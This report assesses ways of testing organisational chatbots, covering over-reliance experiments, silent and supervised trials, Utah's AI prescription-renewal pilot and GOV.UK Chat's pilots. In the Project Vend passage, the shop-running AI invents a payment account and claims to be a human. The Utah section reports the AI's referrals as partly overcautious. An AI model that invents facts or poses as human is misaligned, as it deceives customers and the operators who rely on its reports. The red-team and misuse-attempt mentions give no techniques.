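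The council may still have reason to keep explanations. On these figures, links alone protect people best when the chatbot is wrong, but links with an explanation help more when it is right. If the chatbot's accuracy is above about 57%, more people would get the right answer with both than with links alone. At 90% accuracy, 74% would be right with both and 69% with links alone. The council might still prefer links alone for subjects where one wrong answer does more harm than many right answers do good. These projections assume that people would react the same way to a system that was usually right, which the experiment did not test.

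Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a link got the right answer only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but did not open any. The people who checked may have been more careful to begin with, so the links themselves may have helped less than this difference suggests.

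*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) recommends recording separately whether users suspect an answer, whether they try to check it, whether the check succeeds, and whether they then change what they do. A council that knows only that 75% of volunteers accepted a planted error cannot tell whether they never opened the linked page or opened it and misread it. If they never opened it, a more prominent link might help, but if they misread it, staff need to rewrite the page.

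General warnings have worked less well than links. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, students saw advice, attributed to ChatGPT, in favor of the other. A randomly chosen half also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

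The title overstates this evidence. The confidence interval for the warning's effect on the odds of switching runs from less than half to more than two and a half times. The students were also sceptical to begin with, giving the advice an average weight of 0.15, half the usual figure in earlier research, so the warning had little excess trust to remove. Residents who believe that GOV.UK cannot be wrong might react differently. Because both diagnoses were defensible, the trial measured how readily students took advice, not how often they accepted errors.

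Bo and colleagues compared three remedies for over-reliance in an experiment with 400 people, who answered logic questions from a law school entrance test and estimated the number of beans in a jar. Some saw a warning beside the model's advice, some saw highlighting on the words the model was least sure of, and some received advice that implied the answer without stating it. The remedies reduced over-reliance but generally also made people reject good advice. The warning was the only one that helped people tell good advice from bad, and only on the logic questions. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance, and people liked it less. Implied answers encouraged people to rely on themselves but took much longer to read. In some conditions, people's confidence rose more after they had wrongly followed or ignored the advice than after they had made the right choice.

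Expressing uncertainty may work better when it matches the model's actual chance of being right. Blanchard and colleagues describe experiments in which people's confidence moved closer to the model's accuracy when researchers worded explanations to fit the model's internal confidence. In other experiments, people who were told where a system tended to fail became better at detecting its errors in all three subjects tested. But few studies have tried this, and hardly any of the research in the review involved real customers or citizens using an organisation's own chatbot.

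The council could try such a warning with little extra work because its scripted tests have already shown where the chatbot fails. In the weeks around a bank holiday, the chatbot could tell residents to check their collection day on the calendar and link to it. The council would need about 150 volunteers with the warning and 150 without it, each shown one planted error, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in over-reliance from 75% to 60%.

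### Signs in what people do

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that methods for measuring over-reliance have fallen behind the technology. Most earlier studies used systems that gave a single verdict for a person to accept or reject. Conversations with a language model have no clear moment of decision. A user may accept half of an answer, question the rest, and take up an idea from three messages earlier. Many requests, such as those for career advice, also have no agreed right answer.

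They suggest several replacements. Researchers could compare a person's draft with the final text to see how much came from the model, track how the model's influence changes during a conversation, or record whether people open sources. For questions without a right answer, they propose counting people as over-reliant if they relied on the model and did not achieve their goal. This would be unfair to some people, such as a resident who follows the model's correct answer but misses the collection because the lorry broke down.

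They acknowledge that there is little evidence of widespread harm so far, and attribute this partly to the lack of good measures. A serious problem could go undetected for that reason, but the lack of measures is not evidence that one exists.

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of over-reliance in how people use a computer. They recruited 77 people, with an average age of 22, through two universities. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting while participants did three kinds of task with a chatbot. Participants ranked 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. They had up to 15 minutes for each exercise.

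The researchers had instructed the chatbot to give wrong information and to defend it if challenged. For the summary (11 possible errors) and the trip (20), they measured over-reliance as the share of planted errors that remained in the participant's work. For the ranking, they compared each person's score with and without the chatbot and scaled the difference against other participants. The scaled difference can show who relied on the chatbot more than others, but not how many errors anyone accepted.

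A program then grouped similar stretches of activity, each 10 to 60 seconds long. It found 154 groups, of which 54 passed the researchers' checks and 18 had clearly high or low over-reliance. The researchers described five patterns from these.

| Behaviour | People who over-relied more | People who over-relied less |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing | Pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text |
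| Reading the task | Did not show the pattern of careful reading at the start | Read the task carefully before starting |
| Consulting the chatbot | Went back to it for each item they ranked | Read its answer, then did the ranking themselves |
| Editing | Scrolled quickly and moved large blocks of text | Went to particular words and corrected them |
| Hesitating | Paused, questioned the chatbot, then accepted its answer | Did not show this pattern |

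Only nine people showed the hesitation pattern, but it is the most worrying one for a council. These participants suspected something was wrong, then raised their doubts with the chatbot that had made the mistake. One said the chatbot had convinced them. A council could search its transcripts for residents who question an answer, and have the chatbot first show them the source page or the phone number.

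These patterns cannot yet be used to test for over-reliance. Liu and colleagues gave every stretch of activity the score for the whole task, so they cannot show that a particular act of copying led to an error. Someone with 15 minutes to plan a trip may paste whole paragraphs just to save time. They also say they have too little data to build a model that predicts over-reliance. Residents who ask about bins rarely copy or edit anything, so a council would have to look for other signs, such as whether people open the links.

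### Why surveys and interviews are not enough

Residents who accept a wrong answer usually do not know it is wrong, so they cannot report the mistake in a survey. Their satisfaction may even rise as their judgment gets worse. When Theta was wrong and gave no links, adding an explanation raised people's rating of its justification from 2.8 to 5.5 out of 7. The share who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 65% to 28%, and slightly more people accepted the wrong answer.

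GOV.UK Chat's surveys also suggest that satisfaction does not track accuracy. In the first experiment, just under 65% of 157 respondents were satisfied. GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) gives 64% for the later app trial, although accuracy had risen from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. The later survey seems to have had only 45 responses, too few to rule out a moderate change. In a separate test, satisfaction rose when the team simulated faster answers, although speed has nothing to do with whether users believe incorrect answers.

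People's statements about checking are no more reliable. GDS (2026) reports that people in research sessions valued having direct links to the source guidance. They may well have meant it, but most of Kim and colleagues' participants never opened a link. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud. The rate of opening sources was 63.8% in those sessions and 25.8% in the online experiment, where nobody was watching. The tasks also differed, but an observer probably makes people more careful. Liu and colleagues dropped thinking aloud from their study after pilot participants either stopped talking or found it made the task harder.

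Interviews still help explain why people behave as they do. A log of clicks would not show that a resident blamed a wrong answer on their own wording. The council should first record what volunteers do with a planted error, then tell them about it and ask what they were thinking.

### Habits that form over months

A short trial measures how people behave while the chatbot is new and the warnings are fresh. GDS's app trial lasted four weeks, and its 641 users asked 2,670 questions, or about four each. If one answer in ten was wrong and errors fell at random, someone who asked four questions had a 66% chance of seeing no wrong answers. At 98% accuracy, the chance would be 92%, and a resident who asked four questions a month would wait about a year, on average, for the first mistake, and might have stopped opening the links by then.

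Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish over-reliance on a particular answer from dependence, which develops when people use a model for so long that they lose the skill or the will to do without it. Dependence may be harmless if a council's chatbot only answers questions about bin collections. It would matter more if residents stopped checking anything the chatbot told them and the council then added advice on benefits or debt. People can also become too distrustful, and sometimes refuse a system's good advice after catching it in one mistake.

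To detect such changes, the council could invite some of its volunteers back after three and six months of normal use and give them new tasks with one planted error. It should give the same tasks to people who have never used the chatbot. If the regular users accept the error more often than the newcomers, habit is a likely cause, although people who keep using a chatbot for six months may have trusted it more from the start. Comparing the regular users' results with those from their first trial would help separate the two explanations. Between these sessions, the council can track the share of answers whose links residents open each month, without planting errors in the live service.

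## Live trials in which people check the model's work or losses are capped

Volunteers who do made-up tasks lose nothing if the chatbot misleads them. To find out how it handles real problems, the council has to test it on some while preventing its mistakes from hurting anyone.

| Design | What limits the harm | What the council learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Nobody acts on the output | How the model handles the cases that actually arrive | How people would respond to it |
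| Review before release | A person approves or corrects each reply | Which drafts need correcting | What the uncorrected drafts would have done |
| Supervised session | A person watches and can stop it | How a whole conversation develops | What happens when nobody is watching |
| Capped loss | A limit on money or other damage | What the system does when it acts alone | Mistakes that the cap makes impossible |

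### Silent trials

The council could run the chatbot on the emails that residents already send, while staff answer them as usual. After a month it might have 1,000 pairs of replies to compare. The questions would be in residents' own words, each kind would come up as often as it normally does, and no resident would receive a wrong answer from the chatbot. The council would learn much less about how the chatbot handles conversations, because residents would not see its replies. If it asked for a street name, for example, it would get no answer.

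Singapore General Hospital used a variant of this design for a chatbot that advises staff on preparing patients for surgery. In *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024), five nurses and five junior doctors first made their decisions as usual, asking a senior doctor if necessary. Only then could they ask the chatbot and record whether its recommendation matched. This order protects patients and stops the chatbot from influencing the decisions it is compared with. But staff who have already decided a case know which details matter, so they probably write clearer questions than they would have before deciding. The same staff also judged whether the chatbot's recommendations matched their decisions.

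A trial can hide one part of a model's output and show the rest. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) did this with AMIE, a Google system that questions patients by text before they see a doctor. AMIE wrote a plan of tests, treatment and follow-up for each patient, and the researchers stored it without showing it to the patient or the doctor. For 98 patients, a panel of doctors compared AMIE's plan with the plan from the patient's own doctor. The panel did not know which was which, and guessed correctly only 59% of the time.

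Other doctors who rated the plans found no significant difference in how appropriate or safe they were, but judged the treating doctors' plans more practical and more cost-effective than AMIE's. AMIE had less information, because the treating doctors could examine patients in person. No patient followed AMIE's plans, so the comparison reflects only the raters' opinions of them.

Each patient's doctor received AMIE's list of possible diagnoses before the appointment, which makes the results harder to interpret. The list included the final diagnosis in 88 of the 98 cases and put it first in 55. The researchers took the final diagnosis from the patient's records eight weeks later, and in 52 cases it rested on a doctor's judgment without a confirming test. If the list influenced that judgment, AMIE would get credit for a diagnosis it had suggested. AMIE was somewhat more accurate in these cases,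 though they may have been easier.

### Review before release

A silent trial doesn't delay the council's replies, but residents get no benefit from the model. If a member of staff instead approves each of the model's replies before it goes out, residents get some benefit and the council gets a record of every correction.

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew some prescriptions through the company Doctronic for $4. Its AI checks the patient's identity and existing prescription, asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines, and then recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. The scheme covers 191 common drugs but no controlled substances, and the AI may not start or change a treatment. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws do not allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived the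 requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it will not intervene.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms of the agreement, which lasts 12 months.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
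| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) instead describes the first limit as 250 requests in each group of medicines, but the agreement's limit is 250 patients in all. Across 191 drugs, that averages little more than one patient per drug, so doctors might never check a renewal of a rarely used medicine before it went out.

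In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, who considered about a third of these referrals too cautious. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* quotes the state as saying that "overcaution is appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

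Doctronic has publicly given a higher figure, 97% agreement with doctors. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains the calculation. When the first doctor did not approve a renewal, a second doctor reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of them found the renewal appropriate. This method can only raise the agreement rate, because second doctors did not review the renewals that the first ones approved and might have objected to some. The 91% is a fairer summary, although the reviewers worked for Doctronic and the sample was small. The state has since started an independent review.

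According to State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, the doctors agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other, so some of the disagreement is ordinary. The state has removed one drug from the list. At about three months, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and no disagreement that Doctronic had rated above "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside red team that deliberately attacked the system found possible weaknesses. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

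Between January and September, people made 2,317 requests and the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter, according to KUER figures cited by Nonalgorithmic. That is far below the 72% of cases in which the AI recommended renewal. The two percentages probably measure different things, since the 2,317 requests may include people who gave up or failed an identity check. A council should likewise count every conversation that residents begin, because those that reach a reviewer may be the easy ones.

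In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. The board had learned of the agreement only after it was made. The state refused the next day, saying that a doctor was reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). That review is a good reason to let phase one continue, but it isn't evidence that phase three would be safe. After seven months the pilot was still in phase one.

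The state has meanwhile widened its programme. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, reports three new pilots in October that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes an AI from Nolla Health that will write first prescriptions for acne, again with three stages of review by doctors. Doctronic's results are little evidence of how such a system would perform, because in a renewal a doctor has already chosen the drug.

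### Supervised sessions

Review works well for single replies, but in a conversation it would make the user wait after every message. Instead, someone can watch the conversation as it happens and step in if it becomes dangerous.

The AMIE study ran at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. Patients with an urgent but not emergency problem chatted with AMIE up to five days before their appointment. One of seven doctors watched each chat through a shared screen, out of the patient's sight. The doctor had to stop the chat if there was an immediate concern that someone might come to harm, if AMIE was seriously distressing the patient, if the conversation might cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked to end it. Afterwards, the same doctor talked to the patient and corrected any mistakes.

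To limit how far an undetected problem could spread, the researchers also paused recruitment after ten patients and read all the data, including the transcripts. They made no changes and continued to a total of 100 completed conversations.

No doctor stopped a chat. By the rule of three, the true rate of stopped chats could be as high as 3%. But the trial switched halfway from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies had become slow. Each model handled about 50 conversations, so the upper limit for either model alone is nearly 6%.

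The doctors stepped in three times without ending the conversation. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, one clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation had yet to happen. The patient who needed clearer advice about emergencies might have been at risk without the doctor, but a count of stopped conversations leaves that case out. A council running supervised sessions should therefore record every intervention.

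Patients' attitudes to AI became more positive after the chat. However, they completed the survey after the doctor had answered their questions and corrected AMIE's errors, and there was no comparison group, so the doctor may have contributed to the change. In the 44 surveys from patients' own doctors who had been able to read the transcript or summary, the doctors found it helpful for preparing in 75% and somewhat harmful in one. In over half, they thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did.

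The participants were a narrow group. The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent visits during the study, and 114 patients began a chat. The researchers excluded people with mental health complaints, known pregnancies or no device other than a phone. More than half of the clinic's urgent visits were by people over 60, but only 39% of the participants were known to be 50 or older. Two patients still reached the chat with a problem that the study excluded, because the reason recorded for their visit was not what they wanted to discuss. Some residents will likewise ask a council's chatbot about bins when they are worried about something else.

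### Capped losses

When a system acts by itself, the organisation can cap its possible losses instead of checking each action. A council might let its chatbot refund up to £20 at a time and suspend refunds once the total reaches £500. The council would then lose at most £500, for example through 25 mistaken refunds of £20, and could learn what went wrong. The limit on the total matters more than the limit on each refund, because a resident who discovers a trick can repeat it.

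In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, with help from the AI safety company Andon Labs. The model, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, keep notes, set prices and talk to customers through the office's messaging system. Willison's *Project Vend* reproduces part of its instructions, which were to make a profit, avoid excessively large orders, and remember that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

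Claudius lost money. It was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but employees persuaded it to sell goods, especially tungsten cubes, far below cost. Particle.news' *Anthropic Concludes Project Vend After Shopkeeping AI’s Operational Failures* adds that Claudius repeatedly set the wrong prices and invented a payment account. For a time it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, but thought most of the failures could be fixed, some with a better set-up and some with better models.

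Testing the model on separate questions would probably have missed much of this, because each discount may have looked like good customer service and the damage became clear only when the losses added up. People also behave differently towards a system that controls something they want, while a volunteer with a set task has no reason to haggle.

For the second phase, Anthropic used the newer models Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 and added shops in New York and London. According to AllMind AI's *Project Vend*, Claudius also got tools for tracking customers and stock, a second agent that acted as chief executive, and a third that made merchandise. The Decoder reports that the business became profitable, but that people could still manipulate the AI and it still made legal errors.

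Anthropic changed the models, tools and locations together, so it is unclear which change led to the profit. If it was mainly the tools, a council that only rented a newer model would see little of the improvement. Both phases also used models that are now more than a year old, and newer models may have less of the remaining weaknesses.

Capping losses distorts a trial by changing who tries to exploit the system. The customers of Anthropic's shop were employees who knew it was an experiment, and some tried to fool the model for fun. With so little money at stake, the trial did not test the model against the professional fraudsters who would target a system that could pay out thousands. A spending limit also does not limit the harm from an unlawful promise or a leaked address, so the council would need to block those actions separately.

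### What European law requires

Article 60 of the EU AI Act governs tests of high-risk systems on real cases and sets conditions on consent, duration and whether outcomes can be reversed. A company cannot avoid the Act by calling such a trial research, because the Act's exemption for research and testing before a system goes on the market does not cover testing in real-world conditions (text reproduced by Osborne Clarke, 2026).

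These conditions fit some designs better than others. A hospital can disregard the output of a silent trial or reject a draft prescription, but it cannot reverse the effects of a medicine the patient has already taken. The six-month limit would also have affected a trial like Doctronic's. Phase one alone lasted longer than that, so in Europe the company would have needed an extension while doctors were still approving every renewal.

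As of December 2026, the AI Act seems to regulate the trial of a high-risk system more closely than its sale, because Article 60 applies but most of the rules for high-risk systems do not. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions* says Article 60 applies from 2 August 2026. A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed most of the other high-risk rules. The Slovenian regulator AKOS (2026) says the amendments were due to enter into force on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and migration, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

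The omnibus also widened the range of systems that companies may test. According to Taylor Wessing, Article 60 previously covered systems that count as high-risk because of their purpose, and it now also covers some regulated products. The new *Article 60a* lets member states allow real-world tests of AI in another group of products, including vehicles and aircraft. The council's chatbot might fall under the high-risk rules if a later version helped decide who received benefits.

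### Taking the supervisor away

The main objection to closely supervised trials is that they test the model and its supervisor together. The same problem arises with a Home Office pilot in which staff screened a model's summaries before caseworkers used them. Suppose the council's chatbot gets a share e of its drafts wrong, and the reviewer catches and corrects a share s of those. The share of wrong replies that residents receive is:

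e × (1 − s)

If the model makes errors in 10% of drafts and the reviewer catches 80% of them, 2% of the answers residents receive are wrong. If the council then removes the reviewer, that rises to 10%. Supervision can also hide an improvement. If a better model makes errors in 4% of drafts, but the reviewer grows complacent and catches half of them, 2% of the answers residents receive are still wrong.

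The council can separate the two if it keeps every draft as well as every reply sent. The reviewer's corrections alone would suggest an error rate of 8%, because they leave out the errors that nobody noticed. To estimate those, a second person can read the same drafts without seeing the first one's marks. Say that in 200 drafts, Asha finds 16 errors and Ben finds 15, and 12 appear on both lists. Asha caught 12 of Ben's 15, or 80%, so her 16 are probably about 80% of all the errors:

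16 × 15 / 12 = 20

Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The method underestimates the number of errors if both readers miss the same ones, which is likely with convincing hallucinations. The council can check for this by planting wrong drafts in the reviewers' queue. This is safer than planting errors in residents' answers, because the software can hold back a planted draft even if a reviewer approves it.

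Defenders of supervised trials reply that an organisation can withdraw supervision in stages, as Utah plans to. In phase two, the AI's decisions take effect without a doctor's approval, but doctors still read every one. Comparing the two phases would show how much the earlier reviews had contributed. However, in phase two a wrong renewal may reach the patient before a doctor finds it.

A large cut in review between phases can leave rare errors undetected. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will sample only 10% of cases in phase two, although the agreement requires doctors to review all 1,000 patients' renewals. If one renewal in 200 were wrong, a full review of 1,000 would include about five errors, while a sample of 100 would probably include none. In phase three, if the service handled 1,000 renewals a month and one of them was dangerous, a 10% sample would include a dangerous renewal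 only once every ten months on average.

Each step also needs a pass mark that the system must meet before the next step begins. The Utah Department of Commerce describes two for Legion, another company whose AI renews prescriptions. Doctors must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which allows four disagreements, and on more than 99% of the next 1,000, which allows nine. Doctronic's agreement lists benchmarks without pass marks, and neither Doctronic's 91% nor its 97% would meet Legion's. However, a good system could fail such a strict test if doctors agree with each other less than 98% of the time, and reviewers who know the pass mark might approve renewals too readily.

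In phase three, the AI will still pass difficult cases to a doctor, but it will decide which cases are difficult. The most informative result from phase one is therefore that the first doctor wanted more information on 9% of the renewals the AI recommended. Second doctors overruled about two-thirds of those requests, but without review nobody would have made any of them. Before the council removes its own reviewers, it should search its records for similar cases, where the chatbot was ready to send a reply but a reviewer would have referred the matter to the phone line. If most of these cases concern asbestos, staff can stop checking replies about bulky waste and continue to read every reply about asbestos.

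## Limited public pilots: the case of GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat went through two limited public pilots before its release in 2026. During the pilots, staff did not check its answers before users read them. The Government Digital Service (GDS) has published enough detail about the pilots for readers to test some of its conclusions.

### From prototype to release

In *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the Government Digital Service (GDS) dates the first prototype to July 2023. GDS then ran five phases of about two weeks each, the first three without outside users. Experts graded the answers and the pages the search found, which helped the team choose the chatbot's components. Colleagues from across government tried to make the chatbot misbehave. About a dozen users tried it in the fourth phase, and after good results GDS invited 1,000 people to the fifth. It recruited them from GOV.UK, looking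 for people who were running or starting a business.

This first larger trial showed that the system could not answer questions about some long pages. It treated each page as a single block, and these pages were too long for the model to take in. GDS now splits pages into sections and keeps the headings with each one, so a paragraph about a deadline stays with the name of the tax it applies to. By October 2025, GDS had split about 100,000 pages into roughly 700,000 sections.

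The trial also produced a few hallucinations, mostly after ambiguous or inappropriate questions. GDS dealt with these partly by adding question routing. Before the chatbot answers, a language model classifies the message as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that GOV.UK can answer, and selects a suitable way to respond. One filter blocks inappropriate questions before the model writes anything, and another checks the finished answer. If the website covers only part of a question, the chatbot gives a partial answer and links to the most relevant guidance.

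The web pilot began on 7 November 2024. According to a government press release, up to 15,000 people could take part, through links on 30 business pages. The Government Digital Service's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) adds that people joined through a waiting list, that the chatbot answered only business-related questions and that GDS expected to need four weeks. In total, 10,136 users asked 23,838 questions.

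Some users worded their questions in ways that the chatbot could not answer with confidence, so they got no answer. GDS responded by letting the chatbot ask a clarifying question. Other users wanted to talk to an adviser who could see their personal records. The chatbot could not offer that, but GDS hopes eventually to pass such users to the right department within the same chat.

The app pilot followed in October 2025. GDS limited it to 2,000 users and four weeks, then withdrew access. The 641 people who took part asked 2,670 questions. They used TestFlight, Apple's system for trying out unfinished apps, so the pilot had no Android users. GDS made the chatbot available to everyone with the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026 but did not announce the launch until 14 May.

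### What the pilots measured

GDS used several methods in each pilot, with very different sample sizes.

| Method | Web pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Timed tasks | 99 people, five tasks each | Not used |
| Diaries | 15 people for a week, with 30 hours of interviews and observation | Not used |
| Observed sessions | Part of the diary study | 12 people from three groups of users |
| Survey | 576 responses | 45 responses |
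| Graded answers | 419 conversations and 1,084 pairs of questions and answers | Answers to 1,338 questions within scope |
| Usage records | 4,764 user journeys | 641 users |
| Close reading | 29 conversations | Not used |
| Test of answer speed | Not used | 144 people, four speeds and three ways of showing an answer |

GDS reports that the chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope, that 90% of answers were accurate, and that an answer took 10.7 seconds on average. If the accuracy figure covers only the questions it answered, the chatbot accurately answered about 79% of the questions within its scope (0.88 × 0.90).

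The 88% also leaves out everything GDS judged out of scope. The app pilot's answer review covered 1,338 questions, half of the 2,670 that people asked, and GDS does not make clear whether these were all the in-scope questions or only a sample. If they were all of them, the chatbot answered only about 44% of what people typed, though some of the rest may have been greetings. Organisations that run pilots should publish both percentages, because a person who gets no answer has to look elsewhere whether or not the question was in scope.

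GDS could make the wait feel shorter by showing each answer as the model writes it, which people liked in the speed test. But the second filter checks an answer before the user sees any of it, so GDS would have to redesign some of its protection against harmful answers. The newest models also tended to be slower, and GDS chose accuracy over speed.

### What "accurate" meant

GDS's assessors mark an answer accurate only if it meets all the standards for published GOV.UK content. An answer that addresses only part of a question therefore fails, and GDS says this is often why an answer is marked inaccurate. The share of answers that state something false is probably well below 10%.

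GDS judges the chatbot on six criteria: factual accuracy, factual completeness, whether answers stick to the retrieved pages, whether they address the question, whether the system performs consistently, and whether it avoids embarrassing the government. But GDS has published only one overall accuracy figure, which doesn't show how many of the failed answers were false and how many were incomplete. At 90% accuracy, 1,000 of 10,000 answers would fail. If 900 of those were incomplete and 100 were false, GDS would mainly need to improve how the system finds relevant guidance. If 900 were false and 100 incomplete, it would have a much more serious problem.

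An omission can still mislead someone badly. LITRG, a British group that helps people on low incomes with tax, tested the chatbot in May 2026. *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes a question from an imaginary pensioner with a pension of £33,000 who asked whether to return a winter fuel payment. The chatbot began by answering no, which was right only if the pensioner's taxable income from all sources stayed below £35,000. The answer then suggested checking the threshold and linked to the correct page, but someone who read only the first line could have been misled.

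GDS has also changed how it grades answers. In 2023, the published figures came from experts who marked answers by hand, using ideal answers written by GOV.UK's content designers. Before the web pilot, specialists at the tax authority, HMRC, scored answers as the team improved the system. The 90% figure comes from both experts and automated tools. GDS has not published how often the tools disagree with the experts, so outsiders cannot correct the figure for the tools' mistakes.

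Sampling error is a smaller concern. If the 90% comes from the 1,338 questions in the app pilot, its 95% interval is about 88% to 91%, or slightly wider after accounting for users who asked several questions.

### Why accuracy rose

GDS says that accuracy rose from 76%, its "earliest benchmark", to 90%, so the share of failing answers fell by more than half. The starting point is a little uncertain, because a minister's written answer to a parliamentary question, *Artificial Intelligence* (Vallance, 2024), described the answers in the late 2023 trial as accurate 80% of the time. The 76% may come from an earlier internal phase, or GDS may have regraded the answers by a stricter standard. Measured from 80%, the gain is 10 points instead of 14.

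The cause of the gain is harder to establish, because GDS changed several things between stages.

| Stage | Users | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | 1,000 invited business users | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 |
| Web pilot | 10,136 business users | OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini |
| App pilot | 641 iPhone users | Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Release | Anyone with the app | Anthropic's Claude |

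Newer models probably account for part of the improvement, as do better search, clarifying questions and clearer instructions to the model. The questions also changed, because the web pilot covered only business while the 90% figure covers all topics. A question about starting a company may be harder or easier than one about replacing a driving licence.

GDS may know more than it has published, because it tested each change against fixed sets of questions with known answers and abandoned changes that did not work. To separate the effects of the model and the search, it could run the 2023 questions through all four combinations of the old and new models with the old and new search. The same graders would mark all the answers without knowing which system had written them. This would work only if OpenAI still offered the old model. GDS plans to keep upgrading its model, so it needs to know how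 much of the gain a change of supplier could undo.

### Forty-five survey responses

In a follow-up survey of app users, 73% found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied. GDS does not give the number of respondents beside these percentages, but they very probably come from the 45 survey responses listed among the app pilot's methods, because GDS lists no other survey for that pilot. The percentages also fit that number, since 33 out of 45 is 73.3% and 29 out of 45 is 64.4%. This match alone is weak evidence, because about one in five pairs of whole percentages would fit a survey of 45 people.

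The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals.

| | Late 2023 (157 responses) | App pilot (probably 45 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Found it useful | Nearly 70% (62% to 76%) | 73% (59% to 84%) |
| Were satisfied | Just under 65% (57% to 72%) | 64% (50% to 77%) |

On these numbers, the true change in the share who found the chatbot useful could be anything from a fall of 11 points to a rise of 19, and the true change in satisfaction could be anything from a fall of 16 to a rise of 15.

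Non-response is a bigger problem, because only about 7% of the app pilot's users seem to have completed the survey. If satisfied users were twice as likely to reply as dissatisfied ones, the true satisfaction rate would be just under half. It could equally be higher than the survey's 64%, if dissatisfied users were more likely to reply.

The web pilot's survey had 576 responses, enough to measure satisfaction to within about four percentage points, leaving aside the same possible bias in who replied. GDS does not seem to have published satisfaction figures from it. They would have been a better guide than the app survey, although they would describe an older version of the chatbot.

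### Whether the chatbot beats ordinary search

The 2023 trial did not compare the chatbot with GOV.UK's search box. When readers asked about this, GDS replied that its existing measures of satisfaction with search were unsuitable.

GDS reports in its official record of the chatbot that people in the web pilot found answers faster and more easily with it than by browsing alone, but that it was "comparable to using GOV.UK Search". Users also found the chatbot a better starting point for exploring a subject, because it can combine information from several pages.

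GDS has not published the numbers behind this comparison. It may be based on the 99 people who did timed tasks. At five tasks each, they would have made 495 attempts, and if GDS divided these equally between chatbot, search and browsing, each method would have had 165. With so few attempts per method, a difference of almost ten percentage points in the success rate could be due to chance. One method could therefore be modestly better than another even though the results were "comparable".

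If search and the chatbot are equally quick and easy, search has an advantage because it takes people to the official text, whereas the chatbot adds a chance of error. People can misread the official text too. The fairest measure would be how many people reach the right answer by each route, but GDS has not published that. Its 2026 claim that the chatbot is faster seems to rest on what users said about saving time and on the comparison with browsing.

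A larger randomised comparison is feasible. The Behavioural Insights Team (2024), a British research company, divided about 5,000 people between a control group without a chatbot and four groups that each used a different version of a chatbot other than GOV.UK Chat. In the control group, 62% said the task had not been challenging, compared with 64% to 69% in the chatbot groups. But 92% of the control group found the information trustworthy, compared with 89% to 92% in the chatbot groups. GDS could run a similar experiment by randomly giving half the app's users the chatbot first and the other half the search box first, then asking both groups to complete the same tasks.

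### The 508 attempts at misuse

During the two pilots, people made 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into an inappropriate or harmful reply, about one for every 52 questions. GDS says its filters stopped all of them. Lloyd (2026) told Parliament in another ministerial answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, that every attempt in the October 2025 pilot had failed.

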